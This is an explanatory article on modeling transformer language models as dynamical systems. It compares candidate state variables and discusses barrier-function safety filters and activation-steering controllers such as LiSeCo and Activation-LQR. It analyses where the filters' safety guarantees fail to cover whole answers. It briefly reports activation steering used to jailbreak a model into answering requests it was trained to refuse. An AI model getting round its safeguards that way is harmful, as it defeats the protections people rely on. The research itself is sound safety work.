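# Choosing the state variable when modeling a transformer as a dynamical system

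## What makes something a state, and what are the candidates in a transformer?

Modeling a transformer as a dynamical system means describing it by a set of numbers that captures its present condition, called the *state*, and a rule that computes the next state from the current one and any outside input. For a swinging pendulum, the obvious state is its angle and speed. A transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Several quantities in a transformer could plausibly serve as its state, and researchers have not settled on one.

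The choice of state matters because of how people want to use the resulting model. One use is applying control theory, the engineering mathematics of steering systems that change over time, to language models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to join the two fields, dates the acceleration of this work to 2023. One tool that researchers have carried over is the *safety filter*, which sits between whatever proposes an action and the system that carries it out. The filter leaves a safe action alone and changes an unsafe one as little as possible to make it safe, roughly as a car's automatic emergency brake does. In a language model, the action might be a small change to an internal vector or the choice of the next token. A safety filter's guarantee has the form "the state stays in the safe set", so its value depends on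 what the designer has chosen as the state.

### The test for a state

Let time run in steps $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ A controlled system then has the form

$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = g(x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ is the external input, $y_k$ is the output that an observer sees, and $F$ is the rule for how the state changes. For example, suppose a car is on a straight road that ends at a wall, and $k$ counts tenths of a second. The input is the pressure on the pedals. The output is what a roadside camera records, such as the car's position. The state is the car's position and speed.

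By definition, if two histories lead a system to the same state, the system must respond identically to every future input after either one. A car's position alone fails this test. If two cars are 30 metres from a wall, one parked and the other moving at 20 metres per second, equal pressure on their brake pedals will leave them in different positions a second later. So no function $F$ takes a position and a pedal pressure to the next position. Position and speed together pass the test, at least for an idealised car with no quirks in its engine.

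Language models usually draw the next token at random, so the test for a state must compare probabilities instead of outcomes. The state and future inputs together must determine the probability of everything that can happen next, and knowing the earlier history must not change those probabilities.

More than one description of a system can qualify as a state. The car's position and speed, together with a complete logbook of the trip, also form a state, because a sufficient description stays sufficient when information is added. The logbook is redundant, though.

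### Invariance, reach and visibility

A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in the set stays in it at every later step. Suppose the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so the moving car 30 metres from the wall will hit it whatever the driver does. No driver can therefore make the set of states where the car has not reached the wall forward invariant. But a careful driver can always stay in the set of states where the car can still stop before the wall. Defining this second set requires speed as well as position, so an engineer who chose position alone as the state could not define it.

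Two more properties, controllability and observability, come up throughout the subject. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), a paper on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, frames them as questions. For controllability, the question is whether some input can bring the state from any starting point to any desired one in finite time. For observability, it is whether someone who sees only the inputs and outputs over a period of time can work out the state at the start of that period. The car is controllable, given a long enough road and a reverse gear. It is also observable through the camera, because one photograph gives the position and two taken a moment apart give the speed.

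### The barrier condition

Engineers commonly keep a set forward invariant with a *barrier function* $b$, a score that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. The filter then enforces a limit on how fast the score may fall:

$$b(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) uses the same condition with the length of the time step written out. Two lines show that a safe start stays safe:

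$$b(x_0) \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ 1-\alpha \ge 0 \ \Rightarrow\ b(x_1) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(x_0) \ge 0,$$
$$\text{and by repetition } \ b(x_k) \ge (1-\alpha)^k\, b(x_0) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the largest fraction of the safety margin that the system may lose in one step. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a margin of 10 can fall no lower than 8 after one step and 6.4 after two. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition requires only that the next state be safe.

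A safety filter built on this condition receives a proposed input $u^{\text{prop}}$ and solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

$$\min_u \ \|u - u^{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b(F(x_k, u)) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(x_k).$$

If the proposal already satisfies the constraint, the solution is the proposal itself. At every step, at least one allowed input must satisfy the constraint, which is often hard to achieve.

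The two-line proof does not require $x$ to be a state. If we log a score at every step and find that the inequality held each time, we can conclude that the score never went negative. But a filter has to choose its input before the next step happens, and for that it needs $F$. If $x$ leaves out something the future depends on, as position leaves out speed, the same $x_k$ and $u$ can lead to a safe next step after one history and an unsafe one after another. A filter on such a quantity therefore has to use an approximation of $F$, or a bound that holds for every history compatible with $x_k$.

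### One decoding step

The transformers here are *decoder-only* models, which process text from left to right and feed each token they generate back in as input. In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) writes out a full step of such a model and uses GPT-2-small as the example. GPT-2-small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat" and each word is one token.

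The model first turns each token into a vector, $h_p^{(0)}$, by adding a learned vector for the token to a learned vector for its position. Here $p$ is the position, and the zero means that no layer has acted yet.

Each layer then makes two additions to the vector at each position:

$$h_p^{(l)} = h_p^{(l-1)} + a_p^{(l)} + m_p^{(l)}.$$

The running sum at a position is the *residual stream*: every layer reads from it and adds to it. The term $a_p^{(l)}$ comes from *attention*, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. From a normalised copy of each vector, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. Position $p$ compares its query $q_p$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j \le p$ and gives that position a weight proportional to

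$$\exp\!\left(q_p \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key. The weights add up to one, and the layer uses them to average the values. GPT-2-small does this in 12 parallel heads with keys of 64 numbers each, then joins the results into one vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix. A mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so "cat" can draw on "The" but never on "sat". The term $m_p^{(l)}$ comes from a small network, the multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately after the attention term has gone in.

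After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the newest position and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. This gives 50,257 scores, the *logits* $z_j$. A softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token} = v_j) = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring tokens. The decoder samples a token, say "on", and appends it to the text. The procedure then repeats with four tokens. GPT-2-small can attend to at most 1,024 tokens, so in Pakniyat's description the oldest token drops out once the text exceeds that limit.

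Because of the mask, the vectors for "The cat sat" do not change when "on" is added, so implementations do not recompute them. They store the keys and values of all processed tokens in the *key-value cache* and compute only the vectors of the new token. A newly sampled token belongs to the text but does not enter the cache until the model processes it. This *pending token* is also part of what the model carries from step to step, though it is easy to overlook.

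### Positions and layers as a grid

It helps to lay the vectors out with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top:

| | The ($p=1$) | cat ($p=2$) | sat ($p=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| after layer 12 | $h_1^{(12)}$ | $h_2^{(12)}$ | $h_3^{(12)}$ |
| … | … | … | … |
| after layer 1 | $h_1^{(1)}$ | $h_2^{(1)}$ | $h_3^{(1)}$ |
| embedding | $h_1^{(0)}$ | $h_2^{(0)}$ | $h_3^{(0)}$ |

Information moves up a column through the residual additions and rightward through attention, but never leftward. The only route from the top of the grid back to the bottom is the sampled token, which starts a new column at the right-hand edge.

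One candidate is the *residual stream across layers*. Its value after layer $l$ is a whole row of the grid, with one vector for every position, or a single entry in one column if the modeler follows only one token. In both versions, the next value is one row higher.

The *token-time hidden state* is the newest token's vector after a fixed layer, and it updates with each token the model processes. If the modeler chooses layer 8, the state is $h_3^{(8)}$ now and becomes $h_4^{(8)}$ once the model has processed "on". For GPT-2-small, this state has 768 numbers, however long the text has become.

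The *key-value cache* covers all the finished columns. Layer $l$ computes its keys and values from the vectors one row below, so the cache covers every row except the top one, which no later layer reads. Each token adds a key and a value, each with 768 numbers, in each of 12 layers, for a total of 18,432 numbers. A full window of 1,024 tokens takes about 18.9 million numbers.

The *token string* is the list of tokens that label the grid's columns. With fixed weights, it determines every vector in the grid, so it is a fourth description of the same situation. A full GPT-2-small context window takes about two kilobytes in this form.

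### Layer time and token time

On this grid, "the next step" can mean one row up or one column to the right. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes separate clocks for depth and generation, and a third clock for training that is stopped while the model generates text. The depth and generation clocks are nested, because each tick of the generation clock includes a complete pass through the layers.

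The two kinds of time have little in common mathematically. In *layer time*, the system is deterministic once the input is fixed. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the run ends after a set number of steps, between 6 and about 100 according to Farid. In *token time*, the same weights apply at every step, but sampling makes the outcome random, and the process continues until the model emits an end token or reaches some limit. A property that holds "at every later step" may therefore hold up to layer 12 for one token, or until the end of the conversation. Pakniyat complains that control papers "routinely conflate" the two processes, and the published definitions of the state lend the complaint some support.

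### What published accounts call the state

In one part of their survey, Nosrati and colleagues define the state as the hidden activations across layers, with input tokens as control inputs and output token probabilities as outputs. In the part on prompting, the state is instead a token sequence, the state space is the set of all possible token sequences, and each step appends a token that either the controller supplies or the model generates. Both definitions are coherent, but they describe different systems, so a reader who takes a theorem from one part to the other would misapply it.

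Accounts in layer time differ on which tokens' vectors the state includes. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, treat depth as continuous time and take the vectors of all tokens as the state. Their filter acts on the first token's vector to keep a toxicity score of the last token's vector below a threshold. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) instead takes a single token's residual vector as the state and treats whatever attention writes into it as an outside input. The paper concedes that this is "a modelling convention rather than a fact", since the network computes that write from the same residual stream. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) also treats hidden activations as states along depth, for deep networks in general, to find which directions in them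 the data can reach and the logits can reveal.

Work in token time differs in whether the state is the text, the key-value cache or a hidden vector. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), an early control-theoretic treatment of chatbots, uses the window of recent tokens. The model samples a token, appends it and drops the oldest one when the window exceeds its limit. Farid likewise uses the whole context as the state for the generation clock. Pakniyat uses the truncated string when describing generation as a random process, and calls the key-value cache an exact internal state, with the incoming token as its input (the proof appears in the section on the cache). *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a model's activations while it writes, uses the hidden vector at a fixed layer and follows it from token to token. The paper calls the query and the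 response so far a "prefix state" and also treats hidden states as "latent system states", but its barrier function scores the hidden vector, not the prefix.

Some of this variety is harmless. Studying how a representation forms inside the network requires layer time, while studying what a user can make a chatbot write requires token time. Many machine-learning papers also call any activation vector a "hidden state" without claiming that it passes the test above. This becomes a problem when an author calls such a vector the state of a controlled system and applies a theorem that holds only for states in the strict sense.

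Suppose a company puts a filter on a chat model and reports that "the state stays in the safe set". If the state is the residual stream in layer time, this means only that certain vectors remain in a certain region during a single forward pass, while the model computes the probabilities for one token. The claim doesn't cover the tokens that follow. Singh and colleagues limit their guarantees to the continuous-time model and its toxicity score, and they list sampling among the things they do not model.

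If the state is the token-time hidden vector, the report can cover a whole answer, but only through one vector at one layer, and only as well as that vector's score tracks actual harm. Tran and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. If the state is the cache, the report covers the keys and values that later tokens can attend to, but the company would have to say which settings of up to 18.9 million numbers count as safe, even for a model as small as GPT-2-small. If the state is the token string, the report covers text that a person can read, and the hard part is deciding which unfinished texts are still safe to continue.

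## What follows if the state is the residual stream across layers?

In layer time, the system starts from the token embeddings and climbs one row of the grid at each step. Stack the vectors of all $n$ tokens into a matrix $H^{(l)}$ whose row $p$ is $h_p^{(l)}$. Each layer then acts as

$$H^{(l)} = H^{(l-1)} + f_l\big(H^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L,$$

where $f_l$ collects the layer's two additions, one from attention and one from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). For GPT-2-small and the three tokens of "The cat sat", the matrix holds 2,304 numbers.

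This matrix passes the test for a state because the function $f_l$ depends only on the previous matrix and the layer's fixed weights. If two prompts produced the same matrix after layer 5, they would also produce the same matrices after layers 6 to 12 and the same logits. This would still be true if we made the same edit to both matrices, since the edited matrices would also be equal.

Each layer has its own weights, so the same matrix would evolve differently after layer 3 than after layer 9, and a modeler has to track the layer number as well. Control engineers call such a system time-varying.

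Even in GPT-2-small, though, the matrix has 786,432 entries for a full window of 1,024 tokens. Most work that treats layers as time steps follows a single token's vector instead.

### One token's vector needs an outside input

"The cat sat" and "The dog sat" have the same third token in the same position, so $h_3^{(0)}$ is the same in both. After layer 1 the two vectors at that position differ, because attention has added information from "cat" in one case and from "dog" in the other. No function of $h_3^{(0)}$ alone can return both results, so one token's vector is not a state by itself.

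The remedy is to treat the influence of the other positions as an input. The causal mask allows an exact version of this, because it makes the keys and values of "The" and "cat" independent of anything that happens in the column for "sat". Write $x_l$ for the newest token's vector after layer $l$, and $c_l$ for the keys and values of all earlier tokens in that layer. Then

$$x_l = G_l(x_{l-1}, c_l),$$

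and $x_l$ is a state for a system with the input $c_l$. Nobody steers this input. It acts like a known headwind on the car, different for every prompt.

*Intrinsic Structure* uses a more compact input, namely the vector $u_l$ that attention adds to the stream. This gives what the paper calls the controlled depth recurrence:

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + u_l + m_l(x_{l-1} + u_l),$$

where $m_l$ is the MLP together with its normalisation. The arithmetic is exact once the sequence of $u_l$ is given. But an engineer who edits the vector changes the token's own query and with it the attention term, and a forecast that reuses the recorded $u_l$ misses that part of the effect.

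### A linear model of depth

The recurrence is nonlinear, and *Intrinsic Structure* replaces it with a *Koopman model*, which is linear in transformed coordinates. A small example shows the idea. Suppose two numbers evolve as

$$a' = 0.5\,a, \qquad b' = 0.8\,b + a^2.$$

The square makes the rule nonlinear. Now track $a^2$ as a third coordinate. Since $(a^2)' = 0.25\,a^2$, each of the three coordinates is a linear combination of the previous three, and the rule has become a matrix. For a transformer, the modeler chooses a list of functions $\Psi(x)$ and looks for matrices $A$ and $B$ with

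$$\Psi(x_l) \approx A\,\Psi(x_{l-1}) + B\,u_l.$$

The match is exact only if the list is closed under the dynamics, as $\{a, b, a^2\}$ is. No practical list for a transformer is exactly closed, so the matrices come from a least-squares fit.

To collect data for the fit, the experimenters ran 128-token sequences of Wikipedia text from WikiText-103 through GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. At sampled positions they recorded the vector before a layer, the attention term and the vector after the layer, for about 400,000 samples on GPT-2 small and 107,000 on Qwen. The main fits used 32 functions, a mix of the vectors' leading principal directions and random nonlinear features, and reduced the attention term to 64 directions.

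| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error on held-out data, separate fit for each layer | 0.263 | 0.326 | 0.244 |
| Relative error on held-out data, one fit for all layers | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.291 |
| Measured growth of the vector's length per layer | 1.111 | 1.077 | 1.326 |
| Growth factor recovered by the fitted model | 1.137 | 1.107 | 1.291 |
| Strongest correlation between state and input | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

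In the first two rows, one shared matrix predicts worse on all three models, which confirms that the rule changes with depth. The next two rows are the best evidence that the fit captures something real. Adding the logarithm of the vector's length to the list of functions gave $A$ an eigenvalue within a few percent of the separately measured growth, though nothing in the procedure forces the two to agree.

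The paper's central claim is that the eigenvalues are a property of the model that can be estimated more precisely with more data. Fits on two separate halves of the data did converge. If the measured rates hold, halving the disagreement between the two fits takes about four times as much data on Qwen and about eleven times as much on GPT-2 small.

For someone who wants to build a controller, the limits matter more. An error of a quarter to a third remains at each layer, measured on 32 chosen features of a vector with 768 to 4,096 entries. The last row of the table shows how far the attention term is from being an outside input, since part of it is nearly a function of the state. That part is small, and the state explains only 8 to 22 percent of the input's variation overall. Still, when the experimenters removed that part and refitted the model, the eigenvalues moved five to nine times as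 much as they differed between fits to two halves of the data. The choice of input therefore changes the fitted model.

The fitted modes are also poor targets for intervention. On a test where GPT-2 small must choose which of two names completes a sentence, deleting eight Koopman modes at layer 9 removed 25 percent of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 60 percent for deleting eight ordinary principal directions.

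### Stability over a dozen steps

Much of classical dynamical systems theory concerns behavior as time goes to infinity. An *attractor* is a set that nearby trajectories approach in the long run, and a fixed point is *asymptotically stable* if small disturbances stay small and eventually die out. A forward pass stops after a fixed number of layers, so it has no long-run behavior. Each layer also applies a different function, so layer 4 may change a vector that layer 3 leaves unchanged.

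Numbers make the difference plain. Suppose every layer shrinks a disturbance by 10 percent. Iterated forever, such a system would be asymptotically stable. After 12 layers, 28 percent of the disturbance is still there when the model computes its logits. Farid concludes that layer time needs finite-time versions of these notions. One of them is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth of a small disturbance $\delta$ over $k$ layers:

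$$\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{\|\delta_{l+k}\|}{\|\delta_l\|}.$$

A positive value means that the disturbance grew over those $k$ layers. It implies nothing about what further layers would have done.

Farid measured how strongly individual layers stretch disturbances in Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. Training made each layer stretch disturbances more, but the directions that consecutive layers stretch became less aligned. These changes have opposing effects on how much a disturbance grows across layers. For example, if a layer doubles disturbances along one axis and halves them along another, two such layers with the same axes quadruple a disturbance along the first axis, but a second layer with the axes swapped undoes the first. An engineer therefore can't tell from the stretch of single layers whether an edit will grow on its way to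 the output, and has to multiply the layers' Jacobians (their matrices of partial derivatives) in order.

Whether an edit grows also depends on whether its length is measured absolutely or relative to the stream. Pakniyat shows that layer normalisation, up to its learned scaling, projects each vector onto a sphere of fixed radius, so the next attention or MLP block receives the vector's direction but not its length. *Intrinsic Structure* reports that the vectors in GPT-2 small grow 4.3-fold across the layers it analysed. An edit that kept its length over that range would shrink to less than a quarter of its original size relative to the stream, and would change the vector's direction correspondingly less.

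Long-run theorems about depth do exist for simplified models. Geshkovski and colleagues, whose results from 2023 and 2024 Farid reviews, treat tokens as particles on a unit sphere that move according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} \propto \exp(\beta\, q_i \cdot k_j).$$

Here $t$ is depth, and three fixed matrices turn each particle's position $x_j$ into its query $q_j$, key $k_j$ and value $v_j$. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one for each particle $i$, $\beta$ sets how sharply attention focuses, and $P_i$ keeps the particle on the sphere. For a broad range of matrices, the particles gather into clusters, and in the simplest cases into a single point. They can also stay near an arrangement of several clusters for an exponentially long time before the clusters merge. This second result is more relevant to a network that stops after a few dozen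 layers.

The equation has no MLPs, which according to Pakniyat hold more than two thirds of a transformer's parameters outside the embeddings. It also uses the same matrices at every depth and has no causal mask. Farid tested for clustering in GPT-2 using an alignment measure that equals 1 when all token vectors point the same way. With random weights, the measure rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, much as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The trained network doesn't show the steady clustering that the theorems describe, so we can't rely on their attractors in a safety argument for a deployed model.

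### How long an edit has to act

An edit made after layer $l$ passes through the remaining $L - l$ layers. In GPT-2-small, a change after layer 8 has four layers in which to work, and a change after layer 12 acts on the logits directly. Then the model samples a token, and the newest column starts again at the bottom of the grid. The vector $h_4^{(0)}$ for "on" depends only on the token and its position, so it contains no trace of any edit to the column for "sat". (Later tokens can still feel the edit through the cache, a route that the section on reach follows.)

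A controller in layer time therefore solves the same short problem once for every token. Early edits have more layers to act in, but the trait the controller needs to measure may not be readable yet. In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) trained a linear classifier on each layer's vectors to detect toxicity, negative sentiment or the language of the text. Accuracy levelled off at around layer 8 in the models they tested, and they intervened only above that point.

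### A controller that does not use the dynamics

LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, treats layers as the time axis of an optimal control problem. In the notation used here, with the earlier tokens' keys and values left implicit, its dynamics are

$$x_{l+1} = G_{l+1}(x_l + u_l),$$

where $u_l$ is now the edit, a vector that the controller adds to the newest token's stream. The original problem is to find the smallest edits, summed over all layers, that keep the classifier's score in an allowed range at every controlled layer. That would require looking ahead through the later layers. The layer maps are too irregular for a closed-form solution, and searching for one numerically would slow down every forward pass. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore drop the dynamics from the problem and solve it at each layer separately.

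Let the classifier at layer $l$ give the probability $\sigma(w_l^\top x)$ that the text is toxic, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and let $p$ be the highest probability allowed. The smallest sufficient edit is then

$$u_l = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w_l^\top x_l}{\|w_l\|^2}\; w_l \quad \text{if } \sigma(w_l^\top x_l) > p, \qquad u_l = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Suppose $w_l^\top x_l = 2$, which gives a probability of 0.88, and the limit is 0.5. If $\|w_l\|^2 = 4$, the formula gives $u_l = -0.5\,w_l$. The new score is $2 - 0.5 \cdot 4 = 0$, which the logistic function maps to exactly 0.5.

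This one line of algebra is essentially the whole guarantee. After the edit, the classifier's score lies in the allowed range at every controlled layer. The guarantee holds for any vector, wherever it came from, because the controller may add whatever it likes in all directions and acts after the layer has finished. The layer map $G$ plays no part in the proof, and neither does the question whether $x_l$ is a state. A later layer is free to push the score out of range, and the controller then pushes it back. This is a weaker achievement than showing that the system, once inside a safe set, can be kept there with the inputs available, although the record of scores looks the same. (Each layer has its own classifier and so its own safe set, which matters for the section on forward invariance.)

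In experiments on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, the scores after the edits fell inside the chosen range in every setting, as the algebra predicts. The edits controlled the text less strictly. Lower limits produced steadily fewer toxic continuations, but even the most extreme settings did not eliminate them. Cheng and Amo Alonso show that controlling the vectors would also control the text if the classifier were right at every point the vectors can reach, but they concede that this rarely holds in practice.

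Their test on unfamiliar material shows how far the score and the text can diverge. They steered English prompts towards Spanish output and had a separate language classifier rate the results. On prompts like those used for training, the classifier gave Gemma's output an average probability of 0.913 of being Spanish. The average was 0.607 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.287 on computer code. Llama and Mistral lost much less, averaging 0.889 and 0.931 on code. The formula satisfies its constraint on code prompts as it does on any others, so the failure lies in the link between the score and the text.

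### Controllers that look ahead

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) interprets common steering methods as *proportional* control, where the correction is proportional to the current error. It extends them to PID control, the standard design in industry, which also responds to the accumulated error and to the latest change in the error. With layers as time, the error accumulates over earlier layers. If a controller keeps this running total during the forward pass, the total is also part of the state, because the current vector is not enough to recover it.

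Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that PID steering computes its signals in advance and so amounts to a fixed schedule. They also fault LiSeCo for ignoring what later layers do to an edit. Their own method, Activation-LQR, approximates the layers around a typical trajectory by a linear system:

$$\delta_{l+1} \approx A_l\,\delta_l + u_l.$$

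Here $\delta_l$ is a deviation of the newest token's vector, and $A_l$ is the Jacobian of the layer map, evaluated at the average vector of a set of desirable prompts. This Jacobian includes the effect of a token's vector on its own attention term, which the attention-as-input model above leaves out.

The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard method from the 1960s, then finds the edits that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared edits. It works backwards from the last layer. Starting from a final penalty $S_L = Q_L$, it computes

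$$K_l = (S_{l+1} + R_l)^{-1} S_{l+1} A_l, \qquad S_l = A_l^\top\big[S_{l+1} - S_{l+1}(S_{l+1}+R_l)^{-1}S_{l+1}\big]A_l + Q_l,$$

where $Q_l$ penalises deviations, $R_l$ penalises edits and the best edit is $u_l = -K_l\,\delta_l$. The gain $K_l$ at each layer thus reflects everything that can still happen above it.

A one-dimensional case shows how the gain depends on the number of remaining layers. Let each layer pass the deviation on unchanged ($A = 1$), penalise only the squares of the final deviation and the edits, with weight 1 each, and allow three edits. The recursion gives gains of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. A deviation of 1 falls to 0.75, then 0.5, then 0.25, through three equal edits of size 0.25. Given the same deviation and a target of zero, LiSeCo would remove all of it with one edit of size 1, and the total penalty would be four times as large.

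Activation-LQR doesn't try to control the whole vector. At each layer it takes the difference between the average vectors of desirable and undesirable prompts and scales it to unit length, which gives a direction $v_l$. The quantity to control is the feature strength $v_l^\top x_l$, and the target $\beta_l^*$ is a chosen multiple of the distance between the two averages. The edit becomes

$$u_l = (\beta_l^* - v_l^\top x_l)\,K_l v_l.$$

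Since the formula uses the actual vector at every layer, errors in the linear model feed back into the next correction.

The keys and values in $c_l$ differ from one prompt to the next, so one matrix per layer may not work for all prompts. Skifstad and colleagues find that the Jacobians of a layer at different reachable vectors are strongly correlated, which lets them compute the gains once and reuse them. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) instead fits a small linear model for each prompt. That model predicts a gain $g_l$ for every layer, the change in an output score per unit of edit, and approximates the effect of several edits by their sum, $\sum_l g_l u_l$. With these gains, it is easy to divide a change among layers so that the total squared size of the edits is small. If three layers have gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, edits of 1, 2 and 2 raise the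 score by 0.9 at a total squared size of 9. Editing only one of the stronger layers would take an edit of 4.5, with a squared size of about 20. Because the linear forecast is approximate, the paper tests its schedules in the full transformer.

The regulator's edits are optimal for the linear system. For the real layers, Skifstad and colleagues derive worst-case bounds on how far the feature strength can stray from its target, allowing for the error of the linear approximation. The method differs from the setting of the classical theorem in two ways. First, it recomputes the target vector from the current vector at each layer, so the targets need not form a path that the network could follow, whereas the standard derivation measures deviations from such a path. Second, it plans only as far as the last layer and runs again in every forward pass, without planning across generated tokens, although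 Skifstad and colleagues suggest that an extended version could treat random sampling as a disturbance. They report better control of toxicity, truthfulness and refusal than earlier steering methods. They also test the regulator for jailbreaking, using it to steer a model towards answering requests it was trained to refuse.

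## Can the newest token's hidden state serve as the state from one token to the next?

A controller in layer time starts over with every token, so a designer who wants to make a claim about a whole answer needs a quantity that continues from one token to the next. A natural choice is the token-time hidden state $h_t$, the vector of the newest token $t$ at one fixed layer.

The newest token's hidden state, $h_t$, would be a convenient state because its size doesn't grow with the text and the model already computes it. After the last layer, it determines the next token's probabilities, since the model computes the logits from $h_t$ alone. But a state must also determine the probabilities at every later step, and a model with one number per token shows how $h_t$ can fail to do this.

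### Two texts with the same vector

Suppose each token's embedding is a single number $e_t$, and one attention layer gives equal weight to all tokens so far. With the residual connection, the newest token's value is

$$h_t = e_t + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j \le t} e_j.$$

Take two texts of two tokens each, with embeddings $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. They give $0 + 3/2 = 1.5$ and $1 + 1/2 = 1.5$. Any rule that turns $h_2$ into next-token probabilities therefore gives both texts the same probabilities. Now let both continue with the same token, whose embedding is 0:

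| Text | $h_2$ | Sum of embeddings | $h_3$ after the token 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 1/3 |

The texts $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both give $h_2 = 1.5$, but adding the token 0 gives $h_3 = 1$ for the first and $h_3 = 1/3$ for the second. No function $F$ can map the same hidden state and new token to both values, so $h_t$ is not a state. If the safe set is $h \ge 0.5$, the first text stays inside it and the second leaves. A filter that receives only $h_2$ must treat the two texts alike, so it either blocks the harmless continuation of $(3, 0)$ or allows the harmful continuation of $(0, 1)$.

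The hidden state $h_2$ omits the sum of the embeddings. That sum and the number of tokens together form a state here, because with the next token they determine the next sum and the next $h$. In a transformer, the key-value cache holds the missing information, as the next section explains.

Below the top layer, the vector leaves out more. Layer 21 attends to the earlier positions again, so two texts with the same vector after layer 20 can differ even in their next-token probabilities.

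### Texts with nearly the same vector

The example is constructed so that the two texts produce exactly the same vector. Real models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, and different texts almost never produce exactly the same one (the section on monitors explains why). If no two texts share a vector, a transition function does exist in principle. It finds the text that produced the vector, appends the new token and runs the model.

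Such a function may be useless for control, because nearly equal vectors can have very different successors. Change the second text slightly, to $(0, 1.001)$. Its $h_2$ is now 1.5015, which differs from that of $(3, 0)$ by 0.0015. After the token 0, the values are 1 and about 0.334, a difference of about 0.67. One step has magnified the gap by a factor of about 444. For a text $(0, 1+\varepsilon)$ with small positive $\varepsilon$, the factor is

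$$\frac{(2-\varepsilon)/3}{1.5\,\varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Barrier theory usually assumes that the dynamics are *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that near any point there is a limit on how much they can magnify the gap between two states. The toy model has no such limit at 1.5. When it magnifies a gap by a factor of 444, a filter needs $h_2$ to within about 0.0002 to forecast $h_3$ to within 0.1. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, has a spacing of about 0.008 between 1 and 2, so it stores 1.5 and 1.5015 as the same number.

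The factor is not an estimate for a trained transformer, whose vectors have many more entries for recording the text. Editing a vector creates a separate problem, because looking up the text behind a vector works only if some text produces that vector. A vector edited by a filter will generally match no text, so the lookup returns nothing.

### Small differences in a trained model

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed hidden states from token to token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model trained to reason step by step. They added a random vector of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the embeddings of a prompt and had the model answer both the original and perturbed versions. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so sampling added no randomness. They measured the *cosine distance* (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the two runs' last-layer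 vectors.

In roughly 90 percent of the pairs, the two runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance stayed small or sometimes shrank. Then the runs produced different tokens, and the distance jumped towards its maximum. Jaca and colleagues had planned to measure the rate of exponential growth, the usual sign of chaos, but exponential curves generally fitted the jumps poorly, so they also counted how many tokens passed before the two runs first differed.

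An observer who tracked only the newest vectors during the quiet phase could have concluded that the two runs were converging. This doesn't by itself prove that the vector is incomplete, because a system can draw two genuine states together for a while and then separate them. A second experiment bears on the question more directly. The experimenters restricted attention so that each token could read only the last $w$ tokens, and recorded how the outcome depended on $w$:

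- With $w = 1$, each token attended only to itself, and the runs never separated.
- With very small windows above 1, they separated almost at once.
- With intermediate windows, they never separated. Identical tokens filled the window before the perturbation could change a choice, and the perturbed prompt then passed out of reach.
- With large windows, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs separated after a delay.

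Whether two runs separate therefore depends on what information from earlier positions is still available to the newest token. Jaca and colleagues conclude that a single hidden vector does not adequately capture the model's dynamical state. They liken the model to a *delay system*, whose next step depends on a stretch of its past, so they compute distances over windows of 16 tokens. Their evidence on whole answers comes from one small model, run without random sampling, and from embedding perturbations that no user could make by typing.

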